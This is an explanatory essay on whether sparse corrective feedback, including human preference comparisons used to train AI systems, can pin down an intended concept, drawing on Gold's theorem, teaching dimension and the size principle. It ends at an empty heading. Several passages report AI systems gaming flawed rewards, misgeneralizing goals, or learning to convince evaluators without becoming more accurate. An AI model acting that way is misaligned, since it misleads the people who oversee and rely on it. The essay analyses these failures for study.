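# Can sparse corrective feedback pin down the concepts an AI system is meant to learn?

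## What it would take for corrections to fix a concept

Corrective feedback is information that a learner's output was wrong, or worse than an alternative. A parent gives it by correcting a two-year-old who calls a cow a "dog". AI companies gather it by asking people which of two answers to a question they prefer, then train the system to produce more answers like the preferred one. Both the parent and the company want to teach a general concept, such as what counts as a dog or a good answer, but they give feedback on only a few particular cases. Researchers who study language learning have long asked whether such feedback can pin down the concept. The question became a practical one when developers began to rely on human judgements to shape how AI systems behave.

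If a learner calls a cow a dog, the correction "No, that's not a dog" rules out this cow but leaves open whether dogs have to be smaller, have to bark, or can't have horns. An AI system has even less to go on when it learns only that a rater preferred answer B to answer A. The rater may have preferred B because it was accurate, or because it was longer or sounded more confident. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that people with limited time attend to fluency, length, format and confidence, which are quick to check, and can miss qualities that take thought to judge.

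A concept is a rule that determines which cases fall under it, and its extension is the set of those cases. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, identifies the concept itself with that set. The intended concept is the one the teacher means the learner to acquire. Examples that fall under it are positive evidence, and information that a case falls outside it is negative evidence, so the parent's "no" is negative evidence about "dog". The hypothesis space is the set of concepts a learner is able to consider. Usually several of them fit everything the learner has seen, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it chooses. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins).

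When the bias favours the wrong concept, the result is misgeneralization, behaviour that fits the training cases but follows an unintended concept on new ones. In a simple case described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the feedback favoured neither. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity". Under the definition used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent performs competently but toward the wrong objective.

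### Four kinds of correction

The simplest correction is the verdict "wrong". It reveals the right answer when there are only two possible answers, such as dog or not dog, but if the system has written an essay, it rules out only that essay. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classify such verdicts as "critique", which is a little confusing because a critique usually says what is wrong and why. They also note that raters find it hard to stay consistent when they judge one output in isolation, because they have nothing to compare it with.

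A preference comparison ("this one is better") supplies the missing reference point, and people find comparisons easier to give than ratings. But a rater who sees two bad answers will pick the less bad one, so the winning answer may not fall under the intended concept. The losing answer may fall under it if both are good, so a comparison is not, strictly speaking, negative evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues add that comparisons convey relatively little information per label, and that models trained on them tend to attribute a preference to the wrong feature.

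Some corrections also supply the right answer, as when a parent says "that's a cow" or an editor rewrites the system's answer. These give the learner positive evidence about one output as well as negative evidence about another. The learner still has to work out which differences between the two mattered, and a rewritten paragraph may differ from the original in twenty ways.

When a teacher explains why an answer is wrong, the explanation can also apply to other cases. "That's not a dog, it has hooves" rules out every hooved animal, including the ones nobody will ever correct the child about. This works only if the child knows what hooves are and understands that the remark applies generally.

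### From comparisons to a policy

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a person picks one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score an answer given its prompt, adjusting it until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The scores have no meaning on their own; as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model only has to rank pairs correctly. Finally, developers train the policy, the system that writes the answers, by letting it produce many answers and reinforcing those that score well. They can then collect comparisons on the new answers and repeat the process. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but the human feedback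 is the same.

The reward model therefore stands in for the teacher during nearly all of the policy's training, and no person looks at most of the answers it scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the judgements behind the reward model as made under instructions and time pressure, by people who may reasonably disagree and who may reward a confident answer that is wrong. So these judgements are not ground truth, unlike the answers to arithmetic problems.

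Human feedback is sparse compared with how much people use AI systems. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the largest open multilingual preference dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day that year, according to OpenAI (2025), which is about as many messages every eight seconds as the dataset has comparisons. The daily figure is probably out of date, since OpenAI then counted about half a billion users and has since passed a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The French government's public comparison site has collected a similar amount of feedback, with *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reporting just over 250,000 votes in about sixteen months.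 Companies likely hold much larger private collections, but one a thousand times the size of the open dataset would still match only a little over two hours of ChatGPT messages.

Each comparison also carries little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice between two options can carry at most one bit on average. Raters in the Zhang and colleagues dataset chose among four answers, so each choice could carry up to two bits. The choices in the whole dataset therefore contain at most about 58 kilobytes of information, not counting the written reasons that accompany 44% of them. Real choices can carry much less than the maximum. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made a total of 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar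 was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. That task has a right answer and takes a second or two, so the result doesn't show whether choices between essays carry more or less information.

The range of the cases matters as well as their number. If a system never offers a religious reply to someone in mourning, comparing any number of secular replies won't reveal that some people want a religious one. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 language models in the usual way and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets included an answer leaning towards traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%. Fine-tuning models to favour a given set of values barely worked with the usual samples, but models fine-tuned on the more diverse ones beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons judged by an AI.

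### Counting the candidates

Whether corrections fix a concept depends heavily on the learner, as a small example shows. Suppose objects differ only in which of ten features they have, such as fur, hooves or a bark. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of object. The teacher has a concept in mind and, with each correction, tells the learner whether one kind of object falls under it.

Suppose first that any set of kinds might be the concept. Then there are 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, a number with 309 digits. Each corrected case halves them, so 2⁹²⁴ remain after 100 corrections. For any kind the teacher has not yet mentioned, each surviving candidate that includes it has a counterpart that leaves it out but is otherwise identical. The survivors therefore split evenly on every open case, and the 100 corrections don't help the learner classify the next one. Riddle (1999) makes the general point that a learner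 with no prior assumptions about the concept has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen. Such a learner gets the concept right only when the teacher has gone through all 1,024 kinds.

Now suppose the concept must be a conjunction, one that requires some features, forbids others and ignores the rest. "Has fur, barks, no hooves" is a conjunction. With three options for each of ten features, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, the number of bits needed to name one candidate is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. For 59,049 candidates that is just under 16, so 16 yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish them all.

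Sixteen answers are enough only if each question splits the candidates about evenly, as "does fur matter?" roughly can. Questions about single objects split them very unevenly. Any given object fits just 1,024 of the 59,049 conjunctions, because each feature must be either ignored or set to match that object. A first "no, that's not one" therefore rules out 1,024 candidates, while a first "yes" rules out the other 58,025. It would take at least 57 negative examples to rule out as many candidates as one positive example. Once the learner has a positive example, though, it can change one feature at a time and ask whether the result is still a dog. Those ten answers, together with the first "yes", fix the concept exactly, for a total of eleven.

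Reasons help both learners, but very unequally. If the teacher adds that nothing with hooves is a dog, the conjunction learner's candidates drop from 59,049 to 19,683. The same reason settles 512 kinds for the unrestricted learner, far more than a bare "wrong" would, but still leaves it with 2⁵¹² candidates.

The teacher and the corrections can be identical in the two cases. The difference comes from the learner's restrictions, which can be wrong. If the intended concept is "barks or has a curly tail", no conjunction matches it, and a learner confined to conjunctions will either settle on a different concept or run out of candidates.

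### Three standards of success

Learning the exact concept is the strictest standard of success, at least where every case counts equally, but it is often unnecessary. A child who would misclassify some long-extinct animal has still learned "dog" well enough. Likewise, an AI system has learned a concept well enough if it agrees with its teacher on the cases that will arise.

For that looser standard there is a neat guarantee, provided the corrected cases are random draws from the same stream as the later ones. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison prove it in a few lines. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of the stream. A bad candidate fits one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). With N candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N·e^(−εm). To push that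 chance down to δ, the teacher needs

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

For the 59,049 conjunctions, 90% accuracy with 95% confidence takes 140 random cases. For the unrestricted learner, the same formula gives 7,128, about seven times the number of kinds of object, so the guarantee is useless for that learner. The guarantee also no longer holds when the stream of cases changes, as with the coin agent, which met this standard until the coin moved.

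A reward model that agrees with the teacher on random cases may still disagree on the cases a policy produces, because the policy learns to produce cases that score well. Suppose objects have ten binary features and the intended concept fixes five of them, so that 32 of the 1,024 kinds of object qualify. A reward model that has learned only four of the five accepts 64 kinds. It agrees with the teacher on 97% of all kinds, so it would do very well in a test on random cases. Yet a policy that has learned to produce whatever the reward model accepts will be wrong half the time if it spreads its output evenly over those 64 kinds, and more often if the missing feature is the hard one to supply.

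This happens in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues list agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Those agents exploited flaws in hand-written rewards, but human feedback has the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

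There are three main views on whether sparse corrections can meet any of these standards. The first is that corrections cannot settle a concept unless something already constrains the learner, as the restriction to conjunctions does in the example. The second is that a learner can infer a concept's limits from what it never observes. For example, a child who has heard "dog" a thousand times, but never for a cow, has some reason to think that cows are not dogs. The third is that an AI system's pretraining (earlier training on vast amounts of text) and reasons stated in words supply what bare corrections lack.

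## The view that corrections cannot settle a concept unless the learner is already constrained

In the counting example, 100 corrections did not help the unrestricted learner with the next case. The same argument works without counting. Any finite record of corrections fits more than one rule, and these rules give different answers for some case outside the record. A learner that has only the record therefore has no reason to pick one of them over another. People learn rules from a few corrections, and usually the right ones, so they must be relying on something besides the corrections.

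More corrections don't weaken the argument, because even a million would leave some case open. The argument fails only if the corrections cover every case the learner will meet, or if the learner cannot consider the rival rules. Sparse feedback by definition doesn't cover every case, so people who hold this view conclude that the learner must already be constrained in some way when the corrections arrive.

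### Quus and grue

The philosopher Saul Kripke described the best-known rival to addition in 1982 and called it "quus". Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has followed both rules, so a teacher can mark hundreds of these sums without giving the pupil any evidence against quus. The rules give different answers for 68 + 57, which is 125 by addition and 5 by quus. Correcting that answer rules out quus, but not a variant that gives 5 once either number reaches 69, another that does so at 70, and so on without end.

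Kripke asked what fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition and not quus all along. Teaching raises a milder question, because we can assume that the teacher means addition and ask only how the pupil could tell. Explaining the rule doesn't obviously help, since "count both piles together" is useful only to a pupil who understands "count" in the ordinary way.

Nelson Goodman, another philosopher, had made a similar point about observation in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue.

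Nobody expects blue emeralds, and one explanation is that "green" is simpler than "grue", whose definition needs a date. Goodman replied that which word is simpler depends on the words you start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same thing with the colours swapped) would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before the date, and bleen if nobody does". Other philosophers reply that green is the more natural property, since green things resemble one another and grue things don't. Goodman himself pointed to habit, since people have extended "green" from old cases to new ones many times and have never done so with "grue".

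All of these replies presuppose a constrained learner, because simplicity, naturalness and habit are inductive biases. But they make the need for a constraint less alarming. If practically every learner that can learn anything prefers addition to quus, nobody has to supply the constraint separately for each concept. A preference is also weaker than a restriction, so a learner that prefers addition can still learn quus if the teacher wants quus and corrects its answer for 68 + 57.

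However, the learner's preferences may not match the teacher's, as with the coin agent. Going to a fixed place is arguably a simpler rule than finding a coin, so a general preference for simpler rules might not have led the agent to learn the intended one.

### A family that no learner can identify from examples

The quus and grue examples show that a learner needs some constraint, but not how much. E. Mark Gold answered this precisely for one idealized setting in 1967, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short version of the proof.

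Gold treated a language as a set of strings, so a language here is the extension of a concept. The learner receives positive examples one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every string in the language appears at least once. After each example, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. This can take any finite number of examples, and the learner doesn't have to know when its guess has become final. A family of languages is identifiable if a single learner can identify every language in it, whatever the order of the examples.

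In one very simple family of languages, L₁ contains only the string "a", L₂ contains "a" and "aa", L₃ adds "aaa", and so on. The family also includes L∞, the language of all strings of a's. No learner can identify this family from positive examples.

To see why, suppose some learner could. A presenter shows it "a" repeatedly. This is a complete presentation of L₁, so the learner must eventually guess L₁. Once it does, the presenter switches to repeating "aa". The stream is now a complete presentation of L₂, so the learner must eventually guess L₂. The presenter then moves on to "aaa" and continues in this way forever. The full stream contains every string of a's, so it is a complete presentation of L∞, yet the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times. The learner could avoid this by guessing L∞ at some stage, say while it is seeing "aaa", and keeping that guess. But then the presenter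 can repeat "aaa" forever, in which case the language is L₃ and the learner is wrong.

The proof covers every possible rule for turning examples into guesses, including rules that use unlimited memory and computing power. Johnson criticizes several writers for missing this. One had suggested that a general preference for certain hypotheses would let the learner succeed, and another that the learner could treat a failed prediction as a sign of error. Johnson gives the example of a learner that switches to a smaller language after 1,000 sentences in a row that all belong to it. That learner fails too, because the presenter can repeat each string more than 1,000 times.

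This family is hard to learn because some candidate languages contain others, and a guess that is too large never conflicts with a positive example. A child who thinks "dog" covers all four-legged animals can hear people call dogs "dogs" for years without meeting a counterexample. The difficulty does not come from the size of the hypothesis space. Johnson points out that an infinite family of languages with no strings in common is trivial to learn, since the first example is enough to identify the language. The family of all finite languages is also identifiable, by a learner that always guesses exactly the strings it has seen so far, but adding a single infinite language makes the family unidentifiable.

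In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families of languages a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Every language L in the family must have a finite subset T such that no language in the family contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can safely guess L. Any other language in the family that fits the examples must include a string outside L, so if that language is the target, a positive example will eventually show that the guess was wrong. In Gold's family, each finite language serves as its own T. L∞ has no such set, because any finite set of strings has a longest member, and the finite language that stops at that length contains the whole set.

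Angluin's condition makes the view precise for learners that receive only positive examples. The set of concepts such a learner considers can be infinite, but it must satisfy the condition.

### How far a few negative examples go

Negative examples remove the difficulty with Gold's family. Suppose the teacher now goes through every string and tells the learner whether it belongs. The learner guesses L∞ until it is told that some string doesn't belong. From then on it guesses the finite language that stops at the longest string the teacher has accepted. If the target is L∞, the learner is right from the start and is never corrected. If the target is L₇, the learner is right once it has seen both a string that doesn't belong and the string of seven a's.

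The learner doesn't need all those labels if the teacher responds to its guesses. Jain and Kinber (2007), in *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, survey a setting in which the learner still sees all the positive examples, and the teacher responds to any guess that includes strings outside the language by naming one of them. If the teacher always names the shortest such string, the learner needs only one change of mind for Gold's family, because once it is told that eight a's are too many, it can conclude that the limit is seven. If the teacher may name any wrong string, it might name one with a million a's, which shows only that the limit is below a million, and no fixed number of revisions is enough for every target.

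Here a single correction settles a choice among infinitely many concepts, because the learner already knows that the language is an unbroken run of strings starting from one a. Without that knowledge, ruling out eight a's would leave open whether nine a's are in the language.

Jain and Kinber also report a much less encouraging result, due to Shinohara. Suppose the teacher supplies a preset number of negative examples, however large, and may pick them arbitrarily. Then learners can identify exactly the same families as they could with no negative examples, provided each language leaves out at least that many strings. Gold's family shows why, if strings may also contain b's. The teacher could give a million corrections that are all strings of b's, and these would rule out no candidates because none include such strings. Random negative examples are sometimes better than arbitrary ones, and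 Jain and Kinber give a family for which one random negative example is enough.

Two carefully chosen negative examples are enough to teach any language whose strings a computer program can list, but only because the teacher can encode the answer in the choice of examples. Baliga, Case and Jain removed most of this advantage by allowing extra negative examples, so that the learner can't tell which ones carry the code. Even then, each additional well-chosen example lets the learner identify some families of languages that it couldn't before.

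Correcting the learner's own guesses is closer to what parents and raters do. Jain and Kinber proved that such corrections, combined with positive examples, are enough to learn any family of languages that can be listed, provided a program can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. The learner can go down the list and guess the first language it hasn't ruled out. If that language leaves out part of the target, a positive example will eventually rule it out, and if it includes a string outside the target, the teacher says so. Only finitely many candidates come before the right one, so the learner needs only finitely many corrections. According to *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, a learner can identify the same families even if the teacher says only that a guess includes too much, without naming a wrong string.

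But this requires a teacher who can notice a mistake anywhere in the learner's guess, which is a whole language and often an infinite one. Someone who rates an AI system's answers sees only a few of the outputs it could produce. Jain and Kinber also consider a weaker teacher, who notices a mistake only if it is no larger than the largest positive example so far. This teacher cannot help with Gold's family. When the target is L₇ and the learner guesses L∞, every mistake has more than seven a's and no positive example does, so the teacher never objects.

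### Detecting a language model's false outputs

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, connect detecting them to Gold's problem. In their setting, the target is the set of true statements, and each candidate is a way the world might be, with its own set of truths. A detector receives true statements one by one and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether everything the model can produce is true.

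They proved that a detector exists for exactly those families that a learner can identify from positive examples. If a learner can identify the truths, the detector can check the model's outputs against them one at a time. Conversely, a learner with a detector can go through a list of candidate sets of truths, running the detector on each as if it were a language model's output. A candidate that leaves out a truth will eventually conflict with the examples, and the detector will eventually flag one that includes a falsehood. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests will, in the end, be the right one, so the learner can identify the target. Gold and Angluin showed that this is impossible for most families, so most families have no detector.

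Karbasi and colleagues appear to make a mistake in their example of this, though it doesn't affect the theorem. They write that no detector exists for the family of sets made up of all multiples of 1, all multiples of 2, all multiples of 3 and so on. But each of these sets has a different smallest number, so a learner that always guesses "the multiples of the smallest number seen so far" will identify any of them. By their theorem, a detector therefore does exist.

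If the teacher labels falsehoods, a hallucination detector exists for every family whose members can be listed, and the proof is short. The teacher goes through all possible statements and labels each one true or false. The detector reports no hallucinations until it reaches a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce. If such a statement exists, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps.

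This result gives very little support to sparse feedback, though Karbasi and colleagues present it as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The theorem assumes that the teacher eventually labels every statement, without errors and with no time limit. The detector doesn't generalize from the labels. It never uses the list of candidates, and a model will pass if none of its falsehoods has been labeled yet. So the guarantee is for exhaustive feedback, where the argument from finite records doesn't apply. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong, which are the questions that matter for sparse feedback. Preference comparisons, which aren't strictly negative evidence, don't meet the assumptions either.

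*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves a similar result for producing text. For a large class of models and most families of languages, positive examples alone aren't enough for a model to learn to produce only valid strings while also covering the whole target language. Adding negative examples makes this possible for every family that one can list. The examples are drawn at random, so the result doesn't depend on a hostile presenter like the one in Gold's proof. Probabilistic replies to Gold therefore need some further assumption about how often each example comes up.

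Kalavasis and colleagues contrast this with a more hopeful theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. If the learner only has to keep producing new valid strings, and may ignore much of the language, it can succeed from positive examples for every such family. This qualifies the view, because a system that doesn't know where a concept ends can still stay well inside it, which would be good enough for some purposes. However, such a system produces a narrower range of outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that never hallucinates because it only ever outputs "I am a language model".

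### What Gold's theorem doesn't show about children

Many linguists and psychologists took Gold's theorem to support the claim that children are born with substantial knowledge of what languages are like. They reasoned that children must have this knowledge because they learn their language even though they seem to get little negative evidence about grammar. Johnson argues that this reasoning uses "learn" in two senses.

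In Gold's sense, a family of languages is learnable if it is identifiable in the limit, meaning that some learner would eventually get any language in the family exactly right, whatever the order of examples and however long it takes. In the ordinary sense, which Johnson calls "acquirable", a family is learnable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal surroundings, will end up with the language or something close to it between the ages of one and five. Neither property implies the other. Children do acquire human languages, but that doesn't tell us whether those languages are identifiable, which is all that Gold's theorem concerns.

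Johnson cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.28 million sentences to acquire a language. A learner required to identify its language within that number for every possible order of examples would fail even when choosing between two overlapping languages, because all 4.28 million sentences could belong to both. Parents don't choose their sentences that way. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which is correct but doesn't stop people's calculators from working.

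So the theorem doesn't show that children need corrections or inborn knowledge of grammar. The proof doesn't involve innateness, and a learner could have picked up its constraints from earlier experience. The same caution applies to AI systems, because no hostile presenter has ordered their training data. But learning in the ordinary sense still requires a constraint, because what counts as acquirable depends on what normal children can learn, and they bring whatever biases they have.

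### The fewest examples that would do

Gold's setting has no deadline, so it can't tell a teacher how many examples to prepare. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured this directly. A set of labelled examples teaches a concept if no other concept in the hypothesis space fits them all. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis space C is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs for its hardest concept:

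TD(C) = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest set of examples that only c fits.

The teacher can't rely on a private code, because the examples have to work for any learner that picks a concept consistent with them.

The earlier learner, which considers only conjunctions of ten features, can learn the concept "has fur, barks, no hooves" from five examples chosen by a teacher. The first two are positive. Both dogs have fur, bark and lack hooves, but one has none of the other seven features and the other has all seven, so none of those seven can matter. The other three examples are negative, and each changes one feature of the first dog by removing its fur, removing its bark or adding hooves. Each change alone turns the dog into a non-dog, so all three features must matter.

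Goldman and Kearns proved that no shorter lesson works. With only one positive example, the learner couldn't exclude a concept that requires some extra feature, and each negative example can establish at most one requirement. In general, a conjunction that depends on r out of n features takes r + 2 examples to teach, or n + 1 if that is smaller. The same learner needed eleven questions when it chose them itself, and 140 random cases to guarantee 90% accuracy.

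The unrestricted learner still needs all 1,024 examples. Even the most helpful teacher can't save it a single one.

A learner that has a bias as well as a restriction needs even fewer examples. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with one by Natarajan, in which the learner always picks the narrowest concept that fits. That learner needs only the two dogs, because the narrowest conjunction that covers both is "has fur, barks, no hooves". The three negative examples are needed only for learners that might choose a broader concept.

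But a small hypothesis space doesn't guarantee a short lesson. Suppose the learner considers just 1,025 concepts: "every kind counts", plus "every kind except this one" for each of 1,024 kinds. To teach "every kind counts", the teacher has to show all 1,024 kinds, since each example rules out only one possible exception. If the learner doesn't consider that concept, a single example teaches any of the others, because the teacher can just show the exception. Addition is very hard to teach by example for the same reason when the pupil takes every version of quus seriously.

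Examples also can't always convey the restriction itself. Goldman and Kearns consider rules with alternatives, such as "has fur and barks, or howls and has a curly tail". A learner can learn this rule from at most six examples if it knows that there are two alternatives and that rules only require features, never forbid them. But it has to know the number of alternatives beforehand, since "there is no way for the teacher to enforce an upper bound" on how many the learner adds.

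All of these figures assume a teacher who knows which concepts the learner could arrive at and picks the best possible examples. Finding the shortest lesson is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, although a simple method that always picks the most informative next example produces a lesson reasonably close to the shortest. People who compare an AI system's answers are in a much worse position than this teacher, because they usually judge whatever answers come up and nobody can give them a list of the concepts the system could arrive at.

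### A burrito with something extra in it

Even millions of labels can fail to settle a concept if they all come from the same limited range of cases. *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a forum post about how an AI could learn what people value, warns that labelled examples may specify "stuff that humans can be convinced is good". In the comments, a reader describes people who want a burrito from an AI with superhuman engineering ability. They show it millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of unacceptable ones and objects that aren't burritos, then ask it for something more like the good examples than the bad ones.

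The AI might build a burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside. None of the bad examples contained such a robot, and the burrito otherwise matches the good ones, so it scores very well on the measure the AI has learned. A burrito containing an entirely new poison would pass for the same reason. The makers could add a robot burrito to the bad examples, but they would have to think of it first, and they would have to do the same for every other such case.

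Suppose the teacher in the ten-feature example labels all 1,024 kinds of object that people can make. If the AI can also vary ten more features that no example has varied, there are 1,048,576 kinds, and the teacher has labelled about 0.1% of them. A system that only sorts burritos made by people would never meet the unlabelled kinds, but one that designs its own burritos might, especially if it is searching for whatever scores best.

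The post's author replied that an AI might first learn which features matter by observing the world without labels, then use the examples to pick out a concept. But the author doubted that even a superintelligence would learn a feature for "safe for humans" if all it ever saw was a million detailed scans of burritos. The author would trust it more if it had also watched people eat the burritos and seen what happened next.

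## The view that a learner can infer limits from what it never observes

English speakers can say "John told the story to Bill" or "John told Bill the story". They can also say "John donated the painting to the museum", but not "John donated the museum the painting", although everyone would understand it. Children learn this restriction even though hardly anyone tells them about it. They can't learn it by rejecting every sentence they haven't heard, because they would then reject acceptable new sentences too. Linguists call this puzzle Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979. Children also don't just stick to the patterns they have heard for each verb, since they use some verbs in ways that adults reject and later stop doing so.

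One explanation is that children notice what they never hear. A child who has heard "donate" fifty times, always with "to", has some reason to think the other pattern is wrong. Researchers call the absence of a case from the input implicit negative evidence when it is taken as a sign that the case doesn't fall under the concept.

But a learner can't infer a limit from most absences. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2026) compares "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" with "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Most people have probably never heard either verb in the passive, yet they accept the first sentence and reject the second. So people who hold this view have to explain when an absence counts as evidence, and how strong that evidence is.

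### Three dalmatians

Suppose a child hears a new word used for three animals, all dalmatians. Both "dalmatian" and "dog" fit these examples, so a learner that only rules out meanings its examples contradict can't choose between them. This was the difficulty in Gold's theorem.

The learner can use probability to choose between the two meanings. Say there are 100 dogs in the area and 10 are dalmatians. If the word means "dog", and the speaker picks examples at random from the animals it applies to, the chance of getting three dalmatians is (10/100)³, or 1 in 1,000. If it means "dalmatian", the chance is 1. The examples therefore favour the narrow meaning by 1,000 to 1.

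Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, describe the general rule, which Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths named the size principle. If a hypothesis H covers |H| equally likely cases, the probability of a particular series of n examples is

p(examples | H) = 1/|H|ⁿ if H covers all of them, and 0 otherwise.

A learner then multiplies this by its prior, the probability it gave the hypothesis before seeing any examples. Suppose the child starts by thinking that "dog" is 50 times as likely as "dalmatian", because people talk about dogs more than about breeds. After one dalmatian, "dog" is still 5 times as likely, but after three, "dalmatian" is 20 times as likely.

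All of this depends on how the examples came about. Suppose the speaker instead comments on whichever animals walk past and says whether the word applies to each. The same three dalmatians would have walked past whatever the word meant, and the speaker would say "yes" to each under either meaning. The ratio is then 1, however many dalmatians walk past.

Regier and Gahl applied the size principle to the word "one" in sentences like "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", where "one" means "red ball", not just "ball". Other researchers had argued that children must be born with the relevant grammar, because every red ball is also a ball and so nothing they hear rules out the broader reading. Regier and Gahl replied that if "one" only meant "ball", it should sometimes refer to a blue ball. They gave a simulated learner four equally likely hypotheses, three of which treated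 "one" as "ball". With two colours of ball, each red example halves the support for the three wrong hypotheses relative to the correct hypothesis. After five examples, the correct hypothesis has a probability of 32/35, or about 91%. In recordings of adults talking with two children, a suitable sentence came up about every 5.3 hours, so a child would hear five in a few days.

The demonstration challenges the first view less than it may seem to. The learner considered only four hypotheses and assumed that each ball was picked at random. Regier and Gahl agree that learning always needs some constraint, and dispute only that it has to be specific to grammar.

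### How much an absence counts

The same reasoning explains why a pattern's absence should be stronger evidence when the verb is common. If a verb allows both patterns and speakers use each half the time, the chance that its first two uses both have "to" is 1 in 4, and the chance that its first ten all do is about 1 in 1,000. But some verbs that allow both patterns favor one of them, so the learner also needs some idea of how verbs usually behave.

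Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, built a model that learns this too. They explain it with bags of marbles. If each earlier bag held marbles of only one colour, a single black marble from a new bag suggests that the rest are black. If the earlier bags held mixed colours, a black marble suggests much less about the rest. In their model, the bags are verbs and the colours are sentence patterns.

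People seem to reason this way. Elizabeth Wonnacott and colleagues taught adults one of two versions of an invented language with eight verbs. In one version every verb occurred in both of two patterns, and in the other each verb occurred in only one. The adults then heard a new verb in only one pattern. Those who had learned the first version went on to use the new verb in both patterns, while those who had learned the second mostly kept to the pattern they had heard. The model did the same. So whether a verb's absence from a pattern counts as evidence can depend on what the learner already knows about other verbs.

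Perfors and colleagues also gave the model counts of how often each verb occurred in the two patterns in adults' speech to a boy called Adam. Without any corrections, the model learned that some verbs allow both patterns and others only one. Like children, it sometimes extended rare verbs to a pattern they had never occurred in, but it did so less for common verbs, and less for all verbs as it received more data.

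However, Perfors and colleagues gave their model the two patterns to compare. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that there are infinitely many sentences a child hasn't heard, and that deciding which of them matter is nearly the same as the original problem. The researchers accept that their model doesn't solve this. It shows how a learner can rule out a pattern it is already considering.

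*What can be learned from positive data?* (Chater, 2004) describes a much more general result that Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978. Suppose that a computable process, possibly with some randomness, produces an endless stream of data. An ideal learner looks for the shortest description of the data so far and uses it to predict what comes next. He showed that the sum of the learner's squared errors over the entire stream is finite, so even without negative evidence, its predictions eventually become almost as good as if it knew the true probabilities.

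A rule against certain sentences makes the description longer, because the learner has to state the rule, but each sentence then takes fewer bits to specify, because there are fewer to choose from. Chater's example is the rule that subjects and verbs agree, which allows "the cow sings" but not "the cow sing". Stating the rule might take hundreds of bits, but it roughly halves the number of possible sentences, which saves about one bit per sentence. A child hears several million sentences a year, so the total saving soon exceeds the length of the rule. This is the size principle in another form, since each halving of the possibilities doubles the odds. Each dalmatian saves about 3.3 bits, so "only dalmatians" is worth adding after three examples if it takes fewer than ten bits to state.

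Solomonoff's theorem is about prediction, though, and a good predictor of what people say will also predict their mistakes. Chater was working with the mathematician Paul Vitányi to extend such results to judgements about which sentences are grammatical. Real learners also can't follow the ideal strategy exactly, because no program can find the shortest description in every case. Chater leaves open whether children do anything like it, and offers the result only as a reply to the claim that learning from positive evidence is logically impossible.

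### Entrenchment and preemption

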